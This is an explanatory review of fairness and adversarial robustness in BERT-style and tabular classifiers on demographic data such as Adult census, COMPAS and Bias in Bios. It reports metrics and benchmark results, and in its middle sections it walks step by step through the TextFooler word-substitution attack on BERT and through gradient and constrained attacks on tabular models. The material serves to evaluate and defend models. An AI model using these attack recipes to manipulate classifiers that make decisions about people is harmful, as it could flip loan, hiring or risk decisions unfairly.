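# Fairness and robustness of BERT-style language models on demographic classification: what the evidence shows

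## The models, the data and the measures

BERT-style language models are neural networks that learn general patterns from large amounts of ordinary text. Developers can then train them to sort texts into classes. In demographic classification, the model predicts whether a person earns more than a given sum, has a job, or will be arrested again. Records about people are usually stored in tables, so developers first write each row out as sentences for the model to read.

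Robustness and fairness both matter when a model classifies real people. A robust model gives consistent answers when someone alters the input, by accident or on purpose. Fairness concerns whether the model favours one demographic group over another, or makes more mistakes about it. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported that judges use scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, to help decide who can go free before trial. Banks score loan applications, and recruiters use software to find candidates. If changing one word can reverse a loan decision, an applicant can reword an application to get it approved, and a clerk's typing error can get someone refused. If the answers change more easily for one group, that group faces more of the risk. Researchers disagree about whether BERT-style models are better in these respects than models built for tables. One study ranks BERT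 above six other networks, while others find no advantage.

### How a BERT-style model works

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google built the original model, BERT. It is a transformer, a neural network that represents each piece of text as a list of numbers (a vector) and updates that vector at each layer using information from the other pieces. The smaller version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable weights.

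A program cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 before the network processes it. Common words have their own entry, but rarer words and most long numbers break into fragments. A figure such as 77516 typically becomes a few strings of digits, and the model has to learn from examples that it is larger than 9000. A misspelt word breaks into different fragments from the correct one, which is one way a trivial edit can change a prediction.

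Pretraining needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. A mask marker replaces 80% of the chosen pieces, a random piece replaces another 10%, and the rest stay as they are. Not all are masked because the marker never appears in later use, and the model should not come to depend on it. BERT also learns to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and the model's first associations with words like "female" or "divorced" come from this text.

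Fine-tuning turns this general model into a classifier. Every input begins with a special marker, and the final vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. The developer adds one layer that converts the summary into a probability for each class, which requires only 1,536 new weights when there are two classes. Training on labelled examples, such as census records with known incomes, then adjusts the new layer and all the old weights together. This takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on a single specialised processor.

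Later encoders use the same basic method. RoBERTa is trained longer on more text, without the task about neighbouring passages, DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to reproduce BERT's outputs, and DeBERTa represents a word's content and position separately.

Generative language models of the GPT family learn to predict the next word, so they process each word using only the text before it, and they classify by answering a question. In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) gave the text-generating model T0 a census record written out as text, asked whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A generative model can do this without labelled examples, whereas BERT needs them to train its classification layer, which starts with random weights. A prompted GPT model may therefore show a bias that a BERT model trained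 on thousands of labelled records does not, or the reverse.

### Models built for tables

Tabular models take the columns directly. Numeric values stay as they are, and each category becomes either a vector of zeros with a single 1 or a learned vector.

- Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it.
- A multilayer perceptron passes all the columns through successive layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each.
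- Wide and Deep joins a perceptron to a linear model that sees the columns and chosen combinations of them.
- DeepFM replaces the hand-picked combinations with a component that learns a weight for every pair of columns.
- AutoInt uses the transformer's attention mechanism to learn which columns to combine.
- TabTransformer runs only the category columns through transformer layers, then feeds the result and the numeric columns to a perceptron.

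Boosted trees are the natural baseline. Hegselmann and colleagues cite several reviews in which boosted trees beat newer neural networks, even carefully tuned ones, on tabular data.

### Turning a row into text

The step from table to text is serialisation. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, displays the rows of the Adult census data, the field's most common test case. One of them reads: 39, State-gov, 77516, Bachelors, 13, Never-married, Adm-clerical, Not-in-family, White, Male, 2174, 0, 40, United-States, <=50K. A template with the pattern "The *column* is *value*" gives:

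> The age is 39. The work class is state government. The education is bachelor's degree. The marital status is never married. The occupation is administrative and clerical. The relationship is not in family. The race is White. The sex is male. The capital gain is 2174. The capital loss is 0. The hours per week is 40. The native country is United States.

The template omits the row's final value because the model must learn to predict it. It also omits the survey weight (77516) and the numeric code for education level (13). Some researchers use an even simpler template. *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses "Age is 25. Sex is male."

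Other templates read more like prose, but they can introduce errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, fit the Adult values into a short description of "the individual" and present the education code as years of formal education. The code for a high school graduate is 9, but an American high school graduate has normally had twelve years of school. Letting a language model write the sentences is riskier. When Hegselmann and colleagues had T0 rewrite the record of a 30-year-old woman from Taiwan, the output attributed her bachelor's degree and 52-hour week to "the man". Such a mistake corrupts the attribute that a fairness test depends on, which is a good reason to prefer fixed templates. The choice of fixed template can also affect how fair the predictions are.

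### The datasets

The Adult dataset, also known as Census Income, has 48,842 records with 14 features from 1994 US census data (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Adult*, 1996). The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, which is true for about 24% of the records.

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used the Adult dataset, and they criticised its income threshold of $50,000. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Most records of Black people and women are therefore labelled "below", and a model can be accurate on those groups by almost always predicting that label. A logistic regression was right on 85% of all records, 91.4% of Black people's records and 92.7% of women's. Ding and colleagues then reconstructed the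 data with exact incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Accuracy and the gaps between groups both changed substantially, so fairness findings on Adult depend partly on the choice of $50,000 as the threshold.

Their replacement is Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. Its employment task, ACSEmployment, has about 3.2 million records for 2018 and 17 features, including age, schooling, disability, citizenship, sex and race. Always guessing the more common class gives 56.7% accuracy, and boosted trees reach 78.5%. The label is 1 only for civilians who are at work, so soldiers and people who are away from their jobs are labelled 0. Li and colleagues use 33,443 of these records and call the task "job application prediction", although the records do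 not come from job applications.

Bank Marketing has also been misdescribed. It contains 45,211 records of a bank's telephone campaign, and the outcome is whether the client took out a term deposit, a type of savings account. Li and colleagues describe it as loan approval, with age as the sensitive attribute, and they appear to have swapped its sample size with Adult's. A disparity on this dataset concerns who buys a savings product and is little evidence of who gets credit.

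The COMPAS data come from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the tool's scores to later criminal records and followed 7,214 defendants for two years. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the vendor, replied correctly that COMPAS is about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. The dispute is over which measure of fairness should count.

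Machine learning researchers mostly use the data to train their own models to predict a new arrest, and the data are weaker for this purpose. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. An arrest is also an imperfect record of an offence. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) cites objections by Bao and colleagues to the outcome label, the measurement of race and the racial bias in the other columns. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, repeats advice to stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods. In the text version, the COMPAS template of Li and colleagues has a slot for whether the defendant reoffended. If reoffending is the outcome to predict, as they describe the task, the input contains the answer.

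Two more datasets consist of ordinary text. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from the open web, covering 28 occupations that range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier has to infer the occupation from everything after the first sentence, and the gender labels come from the pronouns. The Jigsaw toxicity dataset, from the Google unit of that name, contains nearly two million public comments that human raters scored for toxicity. For some of the comments, raters also marked which identities were mentioned. The "group" is therefore whoever the comment is about, regardless of who wrote it. A typical failure is to flag a harmless comment as toxic because it contains the word "gay".

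### Measuring fairness between groups

Let Y be the true outcome, with 1 for the favourable class, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the person's group. The usual criteria compare rates for two groups, a and b:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). Both groups get the favourable prediction equally often.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). People who truly belong in the favourable class have the same chance of a correct prediction.
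- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0. False alarms must be equally frequent as well.

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women has a high income. The men include 300 high earners, of whom the model correctly identifies 240. It also wrongly classifies 70 other men as high earners. The women include 100 high earners, of whom it correctly identifies 60, and it wrongly classifies 27 other women as high earners.

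| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 310/1,000 = 0.31 | 87/1,000 = 0.087 | 0.223 |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 70/700 = 0.10 | 27/900 = 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | 870/1,000 = 0.87 | 933/1,000 = 0.933 | −0.063 |

The model fails all three criteria, yet it is more accurate for women because most women in the example are negative cases that are easy to classify. Comparing accuracy alone would suggest that the model favors women. Ding and colleagues also found higher accuracy for women on Adult.

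A perfect model would select 30% of the men and 10% of the women, which would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity. Whether that violation is a defect depends on how far one trusts the labels. Equal opportunity and equalised odds treat the recorded outcome as true, which is reasonable for a tax return but much less so for an arrest record that may reflect where the police patrol. Demographic parity does not use the outcome, so it avoids this problem, but satisfying it can require wrong predictions where the groups really differ.

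Conventions differ between papers. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, call demographic parity "statistical parity" and subtract the majority's rate from the minority's, which would make the first gap in the table −0.223. When the task is to predict reoffending, a prediction of 1 may mean the bad outcome, and a gap with the same sign then favours the other group.

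Bias in Bios measures the true positive rate for women minus that for men, separately for each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also prove that such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. If women make up 20% of surgeons, and a classifier recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones, then women's share of the surgeons it recognises is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.64), or about 16%, and a recruiter who searches with it sees a smaller share of women than the profession has.

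### Individual fairness

Individual fairness starts from single records. Li and colleagues write I(v) for the set of all records that share the non-sensitive values of record v and may differ in the sensitive ones. As studies usually test it, the requirement is

f(v′) = f(v) for every v′ in I(v),

where f is the model. Adult has two sexes and five race categories, so each person has ten versions, and all ten must get the same prediction. The more general form allows the predictions to differ by at most a constant times the distance between the records.

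A model can pass this test and still treat groups very differently. For example, a model might predict high income for anyone who works more than 45 hours a week. Among ten men and ten women, with five high earners in each group, it might select six men, including all five high earners, and two women, both high earners. Changing the recorded sex never changes a prediction, so the model passes, but its selection rates are 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women, and its true positive rates are 1.0 and 0.4. A model can also fail the test despite equal selection rates. If a developer equalises the rates by setting a lower threshold for women, some pairs of records that differ only in sex get different predictions.

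Real models show the same split. Liu and colleagues removed sex from the Adult prompts they gave to GPT-3.5, a generative model, so changing it could no longer affect the predictions. The gap between men and women shrank from 0.399 to 0.287 in selection rates and from 0.483 to 0.273 in true positive rates, but both gaps were still large. This is probably partly because the prompts kept the "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". That column also complicates the test of switching only a person's sex, because it turns a married man into a female "husband", a record unlike anything in the training data. On COMPAS, *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) finds that the risk score barely uses ethnicity, yet race influences how far the score departs from what defendants went on to do.

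### Measuring robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. The perturbation budget limits how many words can change in a text, how many columns can change in a table, or how far numerical inputs can move from their original values. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to a change in each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs.

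The failure an attacker aims for may be a wrong prediction or an unfair one. In an example from Li and colleagues, two records describe the same 16-year-old girl without a job and differ only in race. The model at first gives her a probability of about 0.12 of being employed in one version and 0.11 in the other. The attack changes "Grade 10" to "Grade degree" and replaces her age with an unknown word, in both records alike. The probabilities rise to 0.42 and 0.52, so only one of them crosses the 0.5 line. The prediction for the original girl is still correct, but it no longer matches that for her counterpart. Robust individual fairness, the stricter standard that Li and colleagues propose, rules out both kinds of failure. For class predictions it amounts to

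f(v′) = y for every permitted perturbation δ and every v′ in I(v + δ),

where y is the true label.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, and lower is better. One minus that figure is the resistance rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and higher is better. They differ in what they count. Many studies attack only the inputs that the model first gets right, and then

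robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 63%. A model with 70% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of only 56%, even though its lower attack success rate makes it look more robust. If a study attacks every input and counts existing errors as successes, the attack success rate is one minus robust accuracy, so attack success rates from two papers may not be comparable.

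Both numbers also depend on the attack. A weak attack misses harmful changes that a better one would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure for that budget. A model can also score well on these measures without being useful. If it predicts "below $50,000" for every Adult record, it is right about 76% of the time, no perturbation can change its predictions, and it satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and individual fairness, but it never identifies a high earner.

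## Attack experiments on text models alone and on tabular models alone

Researchers have mostly tested the robustness of BERT-style models on film reviews and news articles, and that of tabular models on credit, medical and security records. The attacks also differ, because an attacker can change a number by any amount but can only swap one word for another, with no intermediate value between "married" and "divorced". Both kinds of model do badly on their own type of data when the attacker faces few restrictions, and how badly depends largely on which changes the experimenters allow.

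### How a word-substitution attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that researchers still use as a standard test. It needs only black-box access to the model's class probabilities.

1. The program ranks the words by importance. It deletes each one in turn and measures how far the model's probability for the correct class falls. For a text X whose correct class is Y, the importance of word w is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the model's probability for Y. If a deletion alone changes the predicted class, the program adds the rise in the new class's probability. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking.
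2. It takes the most important word and proposes up to 50 synonyms. They come from a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Each candidate needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
3. It filters the candidates. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then compares the sentence before and after the swap, and the program discards any version below a set similarity.
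4. It queries the model with each remaining version. If any of them changes the prediction, the program keeps the one closest to the original and stops.
5. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct class the most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails when the words run out.

In one case, the attack made an older network classify a negative film review as positive by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

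Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking words by importance, so changing as many words without targeting the important ones does much less damage. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

### BERT's original results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. These are the results for BERT on the classification tasks:

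| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack cut BERT's accuracy on the single-sentence reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 86.6% (1 − 11.5/86.0). BERT still did better than the two older kinds of network in the experiment, which kept about 3% accuracy on those reviews and almost none on the full-length ones. The attack also had to change more words to fool BERT. These results were an early sign that pretraining might help, but a model that misclassifies nearly nine in ten attacked reviews is of little use where attacks are expected.

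Jin and colleagues found it easy to make real news look fake and much harder to make fake news look real. If predictions of one class in a demographic task are similarly easier to overturn, a group with more people in that class will face more successful attacks, even if the model otherwise treats the groups alike.

Second, the attacker needed access to BERT itself. BERT correctly classified 88% to 90% of the full-length reviews that had fooled the older networks. It was less resistant on short texts. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy on examples that had fooled the older networks was between 59% and 68%.

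### Whether the edits keep the meaning

An attack shows a fault in the model only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Jin and colleagues checked this with human judges, who gave the original and edited film reviews the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked judges whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of the original text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This is a stricter test than asking whether two sentences are similar, because people may call sentences similar when they share most of their words. The edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". A grammar checker also found more errors in half of the edited texts than in their originals. In one case, TextFooler changed a review's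 praise for a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a model that then classifies the review as negative is arguably correct.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. With these filters, judges agreed on average that the edits preserved meaning. The attack success rate on BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on the single-sentence reviews, and from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8% across five datasets. The word-similarity filter accounts for most of the drop. Removing it raised success on the single-sentence reviews to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

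Much of BERT's apparent fragility therefore came from replacements that were not real synonyms. But the low success rates do not prove that BERT is safe, because a strict filter also rejects some edits that preserve meaning, and TextFooler chooses replacements one word at a time, so it can miss combinations. Under the same strict filters, a slower genetic search raised the success rate from 10.6% to 12.0% of the reviews, but it needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler. Neither search covers misspellings or whole-sentence paraphrases.

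*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the attack success rate "fundamentally flawed" as a measure on its own, because it doesn't reflect the quality of the edits. Without evidence on whether the edits preserve the text's meaning, readers can learn little from a success rate about either the attack or the model.

The choice of test sentences is also a problem, because a model may pass the test on one sentence and fail on a similar one. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) generated natural sentences close to those in the test set, then looked for one whose prediction a single synonym swap could change. They succeeded for 96.0% to 99.8% of the starting sentences, even with models specially trained to resist such swaps.

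Edits to a census record must preserve meaning even more strictly than edits to a review, because almost every content word in the record states a fact. Jin and colleagues list, among other errors, a swap of "kid" for "girl", which adds a sex that the original did not mention. Replacing "never married" with "single" may be harmless, but "divorced" describes a different person, who may well have a different income. Some attacks also check that the original sentence entails the edited one.

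### Newer encoders and other attacks

Better encoders have not removed the weakness. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports that TextFooler reduced DeBERTa-base's accuracy from 90.7% to 9.9% on the short film reviews that Jin and colleagues used, and from 95.2% to 8.6% on SST-2, another set of review sentences. DeBERTa is more accurate than the BERT of 2019 on unaltered reviews, but about equally accurate under attack. The model tested was the original DeBERTa, from 2020, and later encoders such as DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT may behave differently.

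Under TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words, DeBERTa kept 39.7% accuracy on SST-2. Developers can add defences, but their effectiveness varies greatly. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* compares seven on SST-2. The best, TTSO, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.6% to 55.0% with no loss on clean text. Training on gradient-based perturbations barely helped on SST-2, and on the short film reviews it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 5.4%.

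It is also unclear whether training a model on TextFooler's output makes it more robust. Jin and colleagues reported that this training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found no significant change when they averaged over five training runs.

The choice of attack can change which model appears more robust. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that, against a fine-tuned BERT, TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of texts and A2T, another word-substitution attack, succeeded on 25.4%. Fine-tuning BERT on a different dataset beforehand raised A2T's success rate to 33.0% but lowered TextFooler's to 64.1%, so the extra training appears to clearly harm robustness under A2T but slightly improve it under TextFooler.

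### Gradient attacks on table rows

Tabular models take numbers as input, so a white-box attack can follow the gradient directly. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the row, y is its true label and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per column, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that column's value would increase or reduce the loss. FGSM changes every column by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss.

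Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π pulls the row back whenever a step takes it beyond the budget. PGD usually starts from a random point near the original row, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model. PGD is the stronger attack because the best direction often changes after a few steps.

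Suppose an attacker applies FGSM to the record of the 39-year-old state employee from the Adult data, whose income is below $50,000. Researchers usually rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change each value by up to 5% of its column's range. If the model predicts higher income for higher values, the attack raises the age to 42.65, the education code from 13 to 13.75, the weekly hours from 40 to 44.9 and the capital gain from $2,174 to about $7,174. The column for state government may drop from 1 to 0.95 while the one for private employment rises from 0 to 0.05.

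The altered row describes a person who cannot exist. The education code must be a whole number and match the education column, which still says "Bachelors". The value for state employment must be either yes or no. Larger steps can push a value out of its range, for example to negative working hours. An applicant also cannot change their age, although a clerk could mistype it. A system that checks its inputs would reject the altered row before it reached the model, so an attack that ignores these constraints can make a model look weaker than it is in practice.

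*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far rows altered by attacks stray from real data. It tests five attacks, most of them developed for images, on four models and 11 datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and describes no step that repairs impossible values. Nearly all the Adult rows and all the COMPAS rows produced by FGSM, PGD and BIM were statistical outliers. This is unsurprising, because the check used a budget of 0.3, which lets an age change by 22 years. C&W and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that will alter the model's prediction, produced outliers for only 14% to 46% of the Adult rows.

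Against the neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, FGSM and BIM changed most of the numerical columns but at most 1% of the columns that encode categories, while PGD changed about half of the category columns. Eight of Adult's 14 features are categorical, including occupation, marital status, race and sex, so the FGSM and BIM results give almost no evidence of how the models would respond if one of those features changed.

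On Adult, He and colleagues found that attacks needed larger budgets to reach the same success rate against two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, than against logistic regression or a multilayer perceptron. They suggest that the attention mechanism may add some robustness. But some of the transformers' apparent strength may come from attacks that suit them poorly. On several datasets, BIM's success against FT-Transformer fell as the budget grew, in one case from about 35% to almost nothing. A larger budget cannot make a model safer, because it still allows every smaller change. The steps were too large and overshot, and the drop disappeared when He and colleagues used more, smaller steps.

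### Attacks that obey the constraints

Two attacks, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) and CaFA, incorporate the constraints. CAA combines two methods (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*).

It starts with a version of PGD called CAPGD. This converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. For the rule that a borrower's open accounts cannot exceed their total accounts, the penalty could be max(0, open − total). The attack then increases

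L*(x, y) = L(x, y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

where L is the model's loss and the ωᵢ are the rules. A change that fools the model but breaks a rule gains little. After each step, a repair function moves the row back to permitted values, and the step size adapts to the progress so far.

CAA then runs MOEVA, a slower genetic search. MOEVA generates many altered rows, selects the best, and recombines and varies them over successive rounds. It scores each row on the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. Because MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, it also works when gradients are unavailable or misleading.

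CaFA, the Cost-aware Feasible Attack, learns many of its rules from the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as first collecting the permitted types and ranges, then mining "denial constraints", which rule out certain combinations of values in a pair of rows. In Adult, for example, a rule would be that no two people have the same education level but different education codes. Next, a form of PGD alters each column according to its type. Finally, a logic solver checks the row against the mined rules. If the row breaks any of them, the solver frees some of the columns and looks for values that satisfy every rule. The mining becomes impractical when a dataset has too many constraints, which is why Djilani and colleagues left CaFA out of their experiments.

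### What tabular models withstand

Djilani and colleagues took seven trained models and three datasets from TabularBench, a benchmark for constrained attacks on tables, and added two tabular foundation models. The datasets cover loan applications, phishing links and the survival of intensive-care patients. The attacks could move a row a distance of up to 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the share of positive-class records the model classified correctly before the attack, then the share after CAA. These rates cover only one class, so they are not robust accuracy in the usual sense.

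| Model | Loans | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| VIME (neural network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
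| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

On the loan data, four of the five neural networks dropped below 6% under attack, even though every altered application had to obey the constraints. Performance on clean data is also a poor guide to robustness. RLN and STG perform about equally well on unaltered loan applications, but after the attack RLN correctly classified none of the positive cases, while STG correctly classified more than half. STG learns to ignore some columns, which may leave an attacker fewer to exploit.

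STG leads, but the ranking of the other models depends on the dataset. RLN is the weakest model on loans and the second strongest on intensive-care records. XGBoost beats TabTransformer on loans and phishing links but loses to it on intensive-care records. Trees have no consistent advantage over neural networks, nor does the transformer over either.

Testing a model with a gradient attack alone can greatly overstate its robustness. CAA runs a gradient attack, CAPGD, followed by a genetic search. TabTransformer still recognised 36.9% of the positive loan cases after CAPGD, but only 5.6% after the genetic search. For TabICL on phishing links, the figure fell from 82.9% to 20.2%.

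### Trees and tabular foundation models

A decision tree compares each column with fixed thresholds. A small change usually crosses no threshold and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD therefore have no useful gradient to follow, but the tree can still be vulnerable, since a change that crosses a threshold can abruptly alter the prediction.

An attacker can instead use a search such as MOEVA, or craft rows against a neural network and submit them to the trees. The second method, a transfer attack, worked better on the random forest for loans: direct search left it with 27.5%, but rows that Djilani and colleagues crafted against VIME cut this to 6.5%. The random forest's apparent lead over most of the neural networks on that dataset therefore came largely from a weak attack. STG held up better, as no rows crafted against other models brought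 it below 59.8% on loans, so direct attack remained the greater threat to it. Djilani and colleagues did not use attacks designed for trees, which can exploit the trees' known thresholds, so the true figures for trees may be lower still.

Like BERT, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained transformers, but they learn from large numbers of synthetic tables instead of language. They need no training on a new task. The user supplies labelled rows as context along with the row to classify, and the model predicts its label.

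Pretraining did not make TabPFNv2 or TabICL robust. Both fell well below STG on all three datasets in the table. Replacing part of their context with attacked rows can help. Djilani and colleagues report an improvement from 9.9% to 41.2% on the loan data, where STG reached 81.5% after training on attacked rows.

Scholten's bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (2026), shows how a model can appear more robust than it is. On a breast cancer dataset, TabPFN resisted both FGSM and PGD attacks much better than logistic regression and support vector machines did. But rows crafted to fool those simpler models also fooled TabPFN nearly every time, so the direct attacks had missed harmful changes within the perturbation budget. On synthetic data, TabPFN's advantage under FGSM largely disappeared under PGD. The transfer result was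 similar on one of four further datasets, a collection of spam emails, but weaker or mixed on others. Scholten used only numerical columns and placed no constraints on the rows.

### Rankings depend on the dataset

Yadav and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures how similar the new row x is to training row xᵢ, and the weights αᵢ come from training. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, while a recursive feature machine learns which columns to count most. On images, kernel machines were generally more robust than standard neural networks, sometimes by a wide margin. Yadav and colleagues then ran CaFA on three tabular datasets. Each cell gives accuracy before the attack, then accuracy after the repair step under budgets of 0.01 and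 0.075.

| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.3 → 64.2 → 60.0 | 72.4 → 51.2 → 40.0 | 80.8 → 38.0 → 30.4 |
| Phishing | 94.8 → 42.0 → 31.5 | 92.6 → 31.1 → 32.2 | 95.2 → 63.5 → 41.8 |
| Bank Marketing | 87.8 → 84.3 → 64.6 | 89.7 → 85.7 → 85.9 | 89.7 → 75.0 → 70.8 |

On Adult, the neural network is clearly the most robust model at every attack budget. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the other two datasets, but this holds for only one kernel model on each. On Phishing, the recursive feature machine is well ahead, while kernel ridge regression is less robust than the neural network at a budget of 0.01 and roughly equal to it at 0.075. On Bank Marketing, kernel ridge regression is the most robust, and the recursive feature machine overtakes the neural network only at the largest budget.

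Before the attack, kernel ridge regression is 72.4% accurate on Adult, which is worse than always predicting an income below $50,000. In Bank Marketing, about 88% of clients did not take out the deposit, so all three models score about as well as one that always predicts "no". The attack barely changes kernel ridge regression's accuracy on this dataset, perhaps because the model predicts "no" for almost every client.

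The accuracies also cover only the altered rows that satisfy the constraints, so the test rows differ between models and budgets. Before the repair step, the neural network's accuracy on Bank Marketing rose from 87.8% without an attack to 90.3% under the smallest budget. A successful attack could not raise accuracy on a fixed set of rows. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the reversal on Adult is too large to dismiss. The neural network looked better on Adult and the recursive feature machine looked better on Phishing, so a researcher who tested only one of these datasets would have chosen a model based on which one it was.

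### Why the results do not carry over

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on short film reviews, and CAA reduced TabTransformer's to 5.6% on loan applications. These results do not establish which model would be safer for screening loans, because the tasks and records differ and there is no exact way to compare changing one word in six with moving a row by a distance of 0.5.

BERT may be harder to fool on a census record than the results on film reviews suggest. Reviewers express their opinions through several adjectives, many of which have near-synonyms, whereas the number in "The age is 39" has none. The template also repeats the same phrases in every record, and the model might learn to ignore them during fine-tuning. But a record contains only about a dozen facts, so changing one of them could matter more than changing one word of a long review.

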